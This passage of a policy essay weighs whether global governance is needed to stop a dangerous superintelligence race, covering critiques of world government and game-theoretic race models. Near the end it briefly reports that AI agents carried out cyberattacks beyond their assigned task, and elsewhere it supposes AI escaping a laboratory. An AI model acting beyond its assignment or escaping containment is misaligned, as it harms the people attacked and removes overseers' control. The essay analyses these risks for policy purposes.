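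Jebari and Adler define the system by its good effects, much as Bostrom does, so part of the benefit is true by definition. But they have a good answer to the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubted that world unity would reduce the risk much. Thorstad reasoned that a world government would care about roughly twenty times as many people as the American government does, and so would have about twenty times the incentive to protect them. He thought this change was too small to reassure anyone who believes the risk is high. Jebari and Adler reply that the gain would come from removing rivalry, because a world government would have no one to race against. They don't estimate how large the gain would be.

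They then argue that each of the three main schools of international relations theory gives grounds for expecting such a system.

**Realism.** Realists hold that states put security first because no higher authority protects them. In 1947 James Burnham concluded that nuclear weapons would either destroy civilisation or lead to a world empire that alone controlled them. Neither has happened. Daniel Deudney, a more recent realist, argues that states would be safest under a shared institution that restrained everyone's weapons and divided the power to use them among several authorities. Even if he is right, states may not choose it. John Mearsheimer, another realist, rejects the prediction of global governance outright. He argues that powerful states use institutions as tools, and that oceans prevent any state from dominating the globe. Jebari and Adler answer the point about oceans by citing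 nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones and cyber warfare. They leave the point about institutions to others, though it matters more for any agreement between rivals.

Constructivists think that shared ideas shape how states behave. Alexander Wendt argues that people and nations want recognition as equals, sometimes enough to risk their safety for it. A state that denies others recognition faces endless resistance, and the respect of people it considers inferior doesn't satisfy it. States therefore come to recognise each other, then band together against those that break the peace, and finally accept a world state, because only that can make recognition an enforceable right. Wendt guesses that this will take about 200 years. But the desire for recognition as a distinct people can also break states apart. Wendt allows for such reversals, which makes it hard to say what evidence would count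 against his theory.

Liberals expect trade, international institutions and democracy to reinforce each other until war becomes practically impossible. This route has the most supporting data. World trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to about 63% in 2022, and governments created bodies such as the International Criminal Court. But even leaving aside whether trade prevents war, institutions have grown most easily where the great powers had to give up the least. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the court. Britain has left the European Union, the closest existing example of what liberals predict. Francis Fukuyama's 1992 expectation that liberal democracy will become universal also looks less secure now.

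Members of all three schools predict a similar outcome, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Jebari and Adler chose scholars who predict it and these scholars contradict each other. Wendt thinks that only a world state can be stable, while the liberals expect a union without one. If Wendt is right, the liberal union will eventually collapse. Jebari and Adler take no position on which form will appear. Even if they are right about the long run, a system that forms in a century or two can't restrain companies that are trying to build superintelligence now.

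### Whether anything else would work

The One World claim fails if something other than a world authority would also help. Bostrom's own account of the Cold War contains a possible example, in which new technology reduced a Type-2a danger without any such authority. Until the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned towards striking first in a crisis. Then both superpowers acquired weapons that could survive an attack, especially missiles on submarines. Because each could now retaliate whatever happened, neither had much to gain by going first.

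Bostrom would reply that this was fortunate and may not last. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when American forces knew where each Soviet missile submarine was. Better sensors now threaten the smaller nuclear arsenals. Bostrom cites one estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, although he notes that the scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the danger was very low throughout. He also accepts that a world in which striking first was safe would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

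The AI counterpart of the submarine would make it less useful to be first, or protect everyone else from a system launched too early. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, hopes that defensive technology can do this. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he criticises a well-known scenario in which the leading AI quickly gains almost unlimited destructive power. He objects that the scenario leaves everyone else's defences roughly unchanged, although they would have better technology too. If AI also helped them to detect diseases and secure their computers, a head start would be less useful.

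Buterin admits that his argument is weaker the sooner superintelligence arrives. The scientists' objection of 1946 also applies, since a single gap in the defences may be enough for a catastrophe. If AI systems run the defences, people need to be able to trust those systems, and they can't yet trust superintelligence.

Bostrom supports differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers and encourage better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He thinks this can delay the danger but can't solve the problem permanently if destruction is still easier than protection once technology has fully matured.

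In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) points out that neither Bostrom nor Buterin explains how to make markets follow this principle. Many people benefit from safety without paying for it, so companies supply too little of it. Nielsen suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax. But if only one country imposed the tax, developers could move elsewhere, so even a tax might need an international agreement.

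Ćirković proposes that researchers map possible technologies and how each depends on others, so that society could identify the black balls and avoid drawing them. This would help most with dangers that nobody has noticed, and less with superintelligence, since some of the people building it already believe that it could kill everyone. Ćirković also wants to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks drives some people to hate humanity. He warns that mass surveillance, though meant to catch such people, could create more of them.

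Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would probably reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many destructive people a future technology would require. Suppose that 1,000 people would use a certain weapon, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation is between one and 1,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 1 to 10 is as likely as 100 to 1,000. Halving the number of willing people to 500 prevents devastation only if more than 500 are needed, which has a probability of about a tenth (log₁₀ 2 / 3 ≈ 0.1). With a million willing people and a range from one to a million, halving reduces the risk by about a twentieth.

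*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the related objection that few people want a global catastrophe. This is true, but with a Type-1 technology a few such people are enough to cause one, and an AI race could end in catastrophe even if nobody wanted it. The same essay questions whether technological development has to continue. Bostrom thinks stopping it altogether is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. But he accepts that giving up particular lines of research can be sensible. Halting work on superintelligence would be one such choice, though if states are racing, all of them would have to take part.

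States can also make agreements limited to one danger. Bostrom acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol successfully dealt with the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and he suggests starting with modest measures such as background checks in certain biology laboratories. He cautions that each measure covers only some dangers and may not last. Limited agreements are a good reason to doubt that AI safety requires a world government, but an AI treaty binding every capable state would still fit the One World claim.

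Such a treaty might still come too late. Bostrom says that international negotiations can take decades, and that by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The time between a danger becoming obvious and the deadline for dealing with it could be very short, or the deadline could pass before the danger is obvious. He therefore thinks it unwise to rely on improvising cooperation once a danger appears. But building the institution earlier means asking governments to give up power before they are convinced of the danger, and they were unwilling to give it up in 1946, even after Hiroshima.

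## Three arguments that a world government would be a danger in itself

The most serious objection to Bostrom's case for global governance is that a world government might itself become a catastrophe that nobody could undo. Critics argue that an institution strong enough to impose one rule on every country may go on to impose others, even though most people who want binding rules on AI aren't asking for a government with general powers over everyone.

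### Rival states and the problem of succession

In 2005 the economist Bryan Caplan was writing "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter for a book on global catastrophes that Bostrom and Ćirković were editing. Caplan wanted to know whether a totalitarian government, one that tries to control every part of its subjects' lives, could last. In extracts on the blog Econlib (2005), he starts by noting that the main totalitarian governments did not last very long. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lost a war and ended in under thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao Zedong's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

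If totalitarian rule always ends this quickly, it is dreadful but temporary. But if these endings were luck, a future regime could study them and last longer. Caplan thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because new leaders may not share the founder's beliefs. A regime could raise its future leaders in ignorance of other ways of living, but it would then fall dangerously behind freer countries. So it has to let them learn from abroad, and some of them lose faith. A totalitarian world government would have no other countries to fall behind, and no foreign influence would reach its future leaders. Caplan concludes that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and the main technological danger is anything that makes succession easier. In another passage, quoted on Econlib, he gives the example of genetic tests that a regime could use to screen people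 for their political leanings.

North Korea only partly fits this theory. As Caplan predicts, it is now far poorer than South Korea, but its regime has survived next to that rich democracy and passed power from father to son twice. Rival free states therefore don't reliably bring a tyranny down. On the other hand, these successions show that a totalitarian regime can manage succession, which makes a lasting world government of that kind easier to believe in.

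Rivals brought down Hitler, but only through a war that killed tens of millions. Invading a nuclear-armed tyranny would be far more dangerous, so outsiders have largely lost that option. They can still offer an example of a freer society and a refuge for people who escape. *Stable totalitarianism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as the usual causes of a totalitarian state's fall. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and rebels against it would have no foreign allies.

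Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. On Econlib (2008), he quotes this figure from the finished chapter and admits that it involves guesswork. The figure also counts futures in which no world government ever forms. Someone deciding whether to set one up needs to know the chance that it would become totalitarian once it existed, which must be higher. For example, if a world government had a 25% chance of forming in the next thousand years, Caplan's 5% would imply a 20% chance that it then became a lasting tyranny.

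The careers charity 80,000 Hours is less worried. Its *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls such outcomes not particularly likely, partly because the rest of the world would resist the regime. That reason applies to a tyranny in one country, but under a world government there would be no other countries to resist.

### One government, one fatal mistake

Robin Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, worries more about bad judgement than about cruelty. In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, he imagines a person whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when the mood is suicidal. To live 83 years, this person needs about a thousand months in a row without a suicidal mood. Minds are divided, which helps because one part's wish to die rarely wins over the others.

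Hanson thinks a divided world has the same protection. If one power destroys itself, deliberately or because its thinking breaks down, others take its place and its resources. Nothing would replace a single world government, so it would have to avoid a fatal choice every time. If its mood could change once a second, it would need roughly 10^20 safe moods in a row to last a trillion years. Hanson tentatively guesses that this is the largest obstacle still ahead of humanity.

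The calculation is too pessimistic about governments. As one reader replied under Hanson's post, a change of mood has to last for years before it produces a majority in Congress, and opinion shifts gradually under many pressures instead of jumping at random to extremes. Good institutions can slow decisions further. But this only lowers the risk of a fatal choice, and if a world government made one, there would be no other government to replace it.

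A bigger problem, which another reader pointed out, is that the United States and Russia can already destroy everyone else along with themselves. Replacement works only if the other countries survive when one destroys itself. Suppose that ten powers each have an independent 0.1% chance of making a fatal decision in a given year. If each can destroy only itself, the chance that all ten do so in the same year is practically zero. If each can destroy everyone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, which is about ten times the risk from a single government that is just as prone to error.

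Hanson's argument is therefore strong for mistakes that harm only the country that makes them, such as a ruinous economic policy. It fails for superintelligence if premise 1 of the One World claim is true, because one country's mistake would then harm other countries too.

Hanson used to think the danger was distant, because today's forms of government seem too clumsy to run a whole world and people would resist them. He reconsidered in *Beware Competent World Govt* because of futarchy, a system he invented in which people vote on goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If futarchy worked, a world government might become competent. Such a government could keep civilisation from collapsing if it had a good long-term goal, but one that aimed to preserve itself and please its residents might prevent rivals very effectively while humanity lived in comfort and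 dwindled towards extinction.

A global AI authority that could find and stop every secret AI project on Earth would be very capable, so it is hard to calm fears of such an authority by saying it would be too weak to oppress people. An authority that weak would also be poor at preventing extinction.

### Open borders without a world state

Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, opposes world government for the same reasons he supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders. Other opponents of world government are often nationalists who dislike free trade and immigration, but Somin calls nationalism one of the greatest evils of the modern world. He first made his argument in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (Somin, 2017) and later updated it for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

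Somin most values the ability to leave. One vote almost never decides an election, but a person who emigrates changes which government they live under, and so has a good reason to find out about the alternatives. Governments also have to compete for workers and businesses. Under a world government, people with a bad ruler would have nowhere to go. He gives the example of a 15% global minimum tax on multinational companies, which 140 governments have endorsed but many will probably never put into law. A world government could impose it. He considers that a harm, though supporters of the tax might see this as an argument for more authority.

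Voting would also work less well in a world state, because voters would have to judge policies for China, Africa and everywhere else. A single vote matters so little that most people sensibly spend little time studying politics, and many Americans can't name the three branches of their government.

His most serious worry, which Caplan shares, is that a world tyranny would have no free neighbour to overthrow it or set an example. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. Over a century, the chance of dictatorship would be 63%, not the 37% he gives, which is the chance that the government stays democratic (0.99^100). The corrected figure strengthens his argument.

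The yearly risk might not stay at 1%, however. *Singleton*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests from an informal reading of history that dictatorships are not very stable, that governments are most likely to get worse just after a violent change, and that severe declines become unlikely after the first few generations. If so, a world democracy would be in most danger when it was young. But nearly all the evidence comes from countries that had neighbours. The essay raises the question of whether the regimes of eastern Europe would have collapsed if their people had been unable to leave, and notes that history has no good example of a large, isolated, modern democracy.

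Somin concedes that a world government might open the borders that nation states now close. The right to leave is of little use today to someone in a poor dictatorship whom no rich country will admit. He replies that many governments also restrict movement inside their own territory, and that states can lower barriers to migration by agreement.

He also thinks that agreements among a few major powers can solve most global problems. Each power is so large that the deal would collapse if it withdrew, so it could not free-ride on the others. His main example is greenhouse gases, where a small country that cheats does little damage. With superintelligence, one country that cheats could be enough to cause extinction. But an agreement among the few states able to build dangerous AI would still satisfy the One World claim, so Somin's case against world government does not necessarily count against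 that claim.

### Whether a global body would do the job better

A world authority might also be bad at preventing extinction, even if it never oppressed anyone. Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, thinks the idea that global threats need global governance owes a lot to repeating the word "global". Countries stand to lose different amounts from these threats. Warming could make parts of Russia and Canada more habitable, and some countries have much to gain from AI research, so he doubts that every country would give up control.

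He also expects a single institution to suffer from groupthink, because institutions tend to reward analysts who agree with their superiors. In 1983 an analyst at the Central Intelligence Agency described the weaknesses that would soon bring down the Soviet Union, but he was in a tiny minority. If a world authority adopted a mistaken theory of how AI becomes dangerous, there might be no rival institution to correct it.

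Lerner illustrates the value of redundancy with ten independent teams that each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. This is a good reason to let many groups look for ways to make AI safe, because one success could help everybody. But it doesn't justify letting many groups decide whether to launch superintelligence, since one failure could kill everybody, and his opponents' point supports coordinating that decision.

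Lerner's praise of national rivalry has a similar limit. He credits rivalry with the moon landing and accountable national government with the wartime bomb project. Both projects aimed to build something quickly, whereas preventing an AI race requires people to hold back. The bomb project is an especially odd model for safety, since it created the danger that the scientists of 1946 wanted to control. For AI, Lerner recommends voluntary guidelines like those biologists adopted at Asilomar, California, in 1975, but earlier in the same article he argues that scientists could easily ignore such rules when the rewards are enormous.

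Lerner cautions against overstating the fear of a tyrannical global authority, which he treats as one catastrophic risk to weigh against the others.

### Weighing extinction against tyranny

A simple way to do this, from *Singleton*, is to compare how much a world government would reduce the risk of extinction with how much it would add to the risk of tyranny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each year a divided world has a 0.5% chance of extinction, while a world state has a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 0.6% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and tyranny as a loss of *w*, the expected yearly loss, in hundredths, is 0.5 for the divided world and 0.1 + 0.6*w* for the world state.

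| | Divided world | World state |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss if tyranny is half as bad as extinction (*w* = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Yearly loss if tyranny is nearly as bad (*w* = 0.8) | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| Chance of extinction within a century | 39% | 7% |
| Chance of permanent tyranny within a century | None assumed | 43% |

The world state is the better option only if *w* is below two-thirds. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore still disagree about world government. One may think that life under tyranny is usually still worth living and that extinction would be far worse. The other may think that a permanent tyranny would ruin the lives of every later generation, and so could be as bad as extinction or worse (*w* above 1).

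The critics also disagree with supporters about the probabilities, but the invented figure for tyranny is higher than at least one critic's own guess. At 0.6% a year, the chance of tyranny is about 45% within one century and 70% within two, leaving extinction aside. Somin guesses that, even if a world government is established, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two is far less than 50%. A 20% chance over 150 years, for example, is about 0.15% a year. The world state's yearly loss would then be at most 0.25, making it the better option even if tyranny is exactly as bad as extinction. Somin might answer that an ordinary dictatorship is more likely than a totalitarian one, but it would also be less bad.

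Given numbers like these, critics would have to dispute the extinction figures, and several do. Hanson and Lerner doubt that a world government would be so much safer. Caplan thinks the danger is small to begin with. After reading the whole book in which his chapter appeared, including the material on AI, he wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause, and he warned that exaggerated fears of doom could become the excuse for a world government. Much of the argument about world government is therefore about how dangerous the world is without one. If the divided world's yearly risk is only 0.1%, a world state with the same risk offers no benefit to offset the tyranny. If the risk is 1% a year, roughly what Hubinger's estimate implies, the world state in the example is the better choice at any *w* up to 1.

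The example also makes the divided world look too safe by assuming that it can't produce a tyranny. One state might conquer the rest, or gain control of them through a single AI project. If these possibilities add a 0.1% yearly risk of tyranny to the divided world, the value of *w* at which the two worlds are equally bad rises from two-thirds to 0.8.

The comparison also depends on how far ahead we look. If the risks never change, a divided world will almost certainly end in extinction eventually, whereas six out of seven world states that end badly will end in tyranny. With *w* at 0.8 and no other risk of tyranny, the divided world has the smaller expected loss for about 180 years. After that, the world state does, because so many of the divided worlds have died out. A defender of the divided world therefore needs some reason to expect its risk to fall.

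### War and the claim that states are already locked in

Caplan's one exception, nuclear war, is the danger that a world government would reduce most directly. Wars between states have been one of the main causes of mass death, and a single world government would end them. In the comments on *Singleton*, readers objected that there would still be revolts, terrorism and wars of secession. One of them replied that warring political parties are generally less dangerous than warring nation states. This is true of parties in a settled democracy, but civil wars can be as deadly as foreign ones, and a rebellious province might seize nuclear weapons.

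Governments also kill huge numbers of people without fighting each other. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian regimes killed over 100 million people in less than a century. The historical death toll therefore gives some support to both sides, but for extinction risk it matters more which kind of killing could grow until nobody was left. War between states with increasingly powerful weapons seems more likely to do so, since a tyrant usually needs living subjects.

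Some people go further and argue that competing states are already a lock-in. Each state has to keep up with its rivals in weapons and technology, because one that stops may be conquered or lose its influence. A stronger international power could guarantee everyone's safety and end the competition, but no powerful state will voluntarily give up its power to create one. On this view, avoiding a world government doesn't keep humanity's options open, because the dangerous competition will continue however much people's values change over the generations.

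The argument is right that the present system isn't neutral, and that leaving it alone is also a choice with risks. But if powerful states will never give up power, they won't consent to a world government, and the argument offers no other way out of the present system. If they sometimes will, the system isn't locked in. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and now share a currency and many of their laws, so rivalry between particular states can end. A world tyranny would have no separate states left to change in this way, so it would be harder to escape than the present system.

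### An authority with a single task

As an alternative to both a world state and a divided world, governments could create a body that controls the most dangerous AI work but has no say over taxes, schools, migration or who governs each country. Free states would still exist, so Caplan's check on tyranny would remain, and people could still move between countries, as Somin wants. Hanson's worry would apply only to the body's decisions about AI. If such a body cut the yearly risk of extinction to 0.25% and carried a 0.05% risk of tyranny, its yearly loss would be about 0.28 with *w* at 0.5 and 0.29 with *w* at 0.8, lower than for either alternative. These figures are invented too, but they show that someone can accept much of the case against world government and still want binding rules on AI.

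Somin doubts that the limits would hold. The central governments of the United States, Canada and Australia have all gained power over time, especially in crises, despite constitutions meant to restrain them. He adds that a world state that grew out of a more modest institution might be harder to stop, because fewer voters would notice. 80,000 Hours accepts that global monitoring and enforcement may be needed against the misuse of powerful technologies, but warns that totalitarians could capture the institutions that carry them out.

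Somin's three federations are not a close match for such a body, though, because their central governments could raise taxes and armies from the start. The IAEA has neither power, and after almost seventy years it shows no sign of becoming a world government. It has also failed to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. An AI authority that relies on its members to enforce its decisions will have few means of seizing power, but it may be helpless when a great power refuses to obey. Forces that no state can resist would allow it to stop any AI project in the world, but the limits in its charter would then last only as long as their commanders chose to respect them.

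## How rivalry between states affects safety in a model of an AI race

Premise 2 of the One World claim is that some state or firm will build dangerous AI if each stays free to choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a short mathematical model to show how a disaster could happen even if every competitor knows exactly how likely it is. Disaster can even be the most likely outcome in the model, depending largely on enmity, which is how much worse a competitor finds a rival's safe victory than its own.

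### The rules of the race

In the model, several teams, which could be companies or states, race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, a number that stands for its talent, money and computers. Each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that no disaster follows if it wins. Precautions take time, so a team's speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins and switches on its AI, so only its precautions matter.

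| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and no disaster follows | 1 |
| A rival wins and no disaster follows | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster | 0 |

Enmity, *e*, is the largest risk of disaster that a state would take to stop a perfectly safe rival from winning. It ranges from 0, where the state doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Letting a perfectly safe rival win is worth 1 − *e* to the state, and a win of its own with safety *s* is worth *s*, so it prefers to win whenever the risk, 1 − *s*, is smaller than *e*.

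If the disaster is extinction, a government with *e* = 0.5 would accept a 50% risk of killing everyone, including its own citizens. Much lower values are still alarming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, which would put *e* at 0.1 or more.

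### How much safety the leader can afford

In the two-team case, each team knows the other's capability, and the leader's advantage is *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win. The follower then gets 1 − *e* if no disaster happens, so its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*.

The follower can also overtake by cutting corners. Because it starts *d* behind, it has to choose a safety level just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and its expected payoff is almost *s* − *d*. Overtaking is better for the follower if

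*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to *es* > *d*, or *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or full safety if *d* is at least as large as *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it as a special case of a more general model. In their solution, the follower chooses (1 − *e*) times the leader's safety level, which makes the two teams equally fast. The leader would lose the race if it took any further precaution.

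The chance of disaster is 1 − *d*/*e*, or zero when *d* is at least *e*:

| | *d* = 0.05 | *d* = 0.2 | *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| *e* = 0.5 | 90% | 60% | 0% |
| *e* = 0.2 | 75% | 0% | 0% |

These figures show that mild enmity is enough to make a close race very dangerous. In a dead heat, any enmity at all drives safety to zero in the model. The figures are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a country's lead in units of safety. The zeros for risk in the table also depend on the generous assumption that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, which nobody yet knows how to do for superintelligence.

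The leader wins whether both teams cut corners on safety or both take every precaution. With *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, cutting corners gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2, while taking every precaution would give them 1 and 0.5. But if both teams promised to take every precaution, the follower could break its promise, choose a safety level just below 0.8, and win with a payoff of nearly 0.8. Both teams would therefore gain from an agreement that they could verify and enforce.

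This partly supports the One World claim, because it shows why rivals might want binding rules even though they distrust each other. But anything that made *d* at least as large as *e*, such as a bigger lead or friendlier relations, would also make the race safe, so the model doesn't support the word "only" in premise 3. A follower with *e* = 1 would also have no reason to sign an agreement, because it gets nothing whether the leader wins safely or everyone dies.

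### More teams and more information

The outcome also depends on how close the teams happen to be. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. If *µ* is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by skimping on precautions. They then work out the average risk when teams know nobody's capability (even their own), when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everything. With *µ* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

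| | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger rises because the top two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is a third of *µ* with two teams and a sixth with five. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large. With *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the most capable of five is rarely weak.

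This also leaves the racers worse off. The payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives two teams with *e* = 1 that know everything an average payoff of 1/6 each, compared with 1/2 if both were completely safe.

Surprisingly, a team that doesn't know where it stands takes fewer risks, because it can't tell whether cutting corners would make any difference. Armstrong and colleagues say in their summary that danger grows with what teams know about themselves and each other, but their formulas don't always support this. With *e* = 0.5, the race is safer when everyone knows everything than when each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 and two teams, the risk of disaster is 42% when everyone knows everything and 33% when each team knows only its own capability.

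### When luck matters

In the original model a tiny advantage in speed decides the race with certainty, which is hard to believe of research. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. If one state is ahead in speed by *g*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*mg*))

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With *g* = 0.1, the faster state wins 62% of the time if *m* = 5 and over 99% of the time if *m* = 50. When *m* is low, a state gains little by dropping precautions, so it keeps more of them. Risk therefore generally rises with decisiveness.

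This also changes the result about information. States that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and race harder. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, secrecy becomes safer at *m* = 6. The difference in very decisive races may be small, since the original formulas give a risk of about 49% for both openness and secrecy at those settings.

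They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed that it was far behind, and the United States rushed to build more missiles. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four long-range missiles, while they had 40. If the Soviets had shared reliable figures, both countries might have avoided a dangerous build-up. However, one well-chosen case can't confirm a model, and this was mostly a race to produce more of a weapon rather than to invent one.

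Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This matters for AI, since a system might escape from a laboratory that was going to lose the race. If the loser's precautions count too, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution, so it chooses less safety. For example, when the two states' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses 45% less safety by the paper's formula than if only the winner's precautions counted.

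### When a safety advance makes a race more dangerous

In both of these models, the race ends after states choose once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that choose repeatedly as they learn more. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Waiting gives it a chance to learn how to deploy the technology safely, but its rival may deploy first.

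The model's most useful result is that whether states deploy the most powerful version immediately depends on the chance that doing so will cause a disaster. In an example with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states deploy it immediately if the risk is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can do better by waiting, and above 20%, both states can.

If researchers reduce the risk from 21% to 16%, each deployment is safer, but the overall risk of disaster rises because both states now deploy immediately instead of waiting. Once the risk is below 17%, further improvements reduce the overall risk, because both states are already deploying. A safety advance is therefore most dangerous when it is just big enough to persuade waiting states to deploy. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be deploying already, so safety research is more likely to help.

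Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes wait to share a partial advance until they can make the technology much safer. The states in the model know the true risk, but real governments may not know the true risk of AI. A government that wrongly believed its researchers had cut the risk to 16% would have the same reason to deploy as one whose researchers had done so, but the technology would be no safer.

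*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a shared risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If rivals fear the technology, that fear can therefore restrain them without a treaty. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

A bigger lead can make a race safer or more dangerous. In the original model, when capabilities are known, the leader can take more precautions if the follower is further behind. But Stafford and colleagues find that a follower can be most dangerous when it is behind and still has a fair chance of winning by deploying an inferior version immediately. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. The follower takes this risk only when enmity is high, because otherwise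 it would rather lose. The American missile programme fits this explanation about as well as it fits the one based on secrecy.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that rivalry affects safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants chose unsafe development more often when they lagged behind, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. A game is a poor substitute for a decision about human extinction, but the results suggest that unsafe choices are not entirely due to people who enjoy risk.

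One remedy is to give the follower something in return for staying out. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager analyse a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Under the right conditions, each side does better by keeping the pact than by breaking it. The pact is then self-enforcing, so the two sides could coordinate without a supranational authority.

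### Whether nationalism raises enmity

Enmity is a fixed input in all these models, but a state's own policy could change it. Nathan Robinson makes roughly this argument in *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* (Current Affairs, 2026), a reply to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei's long essay *The Adolescence of Technology* came out in January (Kahn, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, 2026). Amodei wanted democracies to form an "entente" that would develop powerful AI before the autocracies and keep them in check.

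Robinson objects that the word recalls the alliances that turned a local conflict into the First World War. He accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which then arms itself. He also thinks Amodei asks the wrong question about China by focusing on whether it is authoritarian, which concerns how a government treats its own people. Robinson argues that other countries should care about whether it is aggressive abroad, and he considers the United States much worse in that respect. He wants the two countries to work together and the United Nations to have more power over technology.

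In the model, Amodei wants to increase the democracies' lead (*d*), and Robinson replies that the attempt will increase enmity (*e*). If the entente doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the safety level the leader could maintain would stay at 0.5. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, is not in a country's own interest because it makes the other side more likely to race. The paper responds to supporters of racing, who treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the best choice whatever the other side does.

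Robinson is persuasive about the security dilemma but less so about China. How a state behaved when others could resist it is limited evidence of what it would do with AI that nobody could resist. His criticism of the United States also works against his conclusion. If China's leaders see America as he does, they have good reason to dread an American victory, so their enmity will be high even if they are entirely peaceful. He doesn't explain how the United Nations would get power over states that can veto its decisions, a problem that already existed in 1946.

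The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio made a different objection to the UN Security Council in September. He said that "the race is not a law of nature" and results from the companies' own choices, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Every disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model also results from choices, and it happens because each team does what is best for it given what the others do. Bengio is right that companies can't use this as an excuse for opposing rules, since binding rules would change what is best for them. But a company that slowed down alone might not make anyone safer, and the risk could go up if a rival with weaker precautions took its place.

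### Amodei's proposal to slow down

By September Amodei had changed his emphasis. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. His two reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that AI agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

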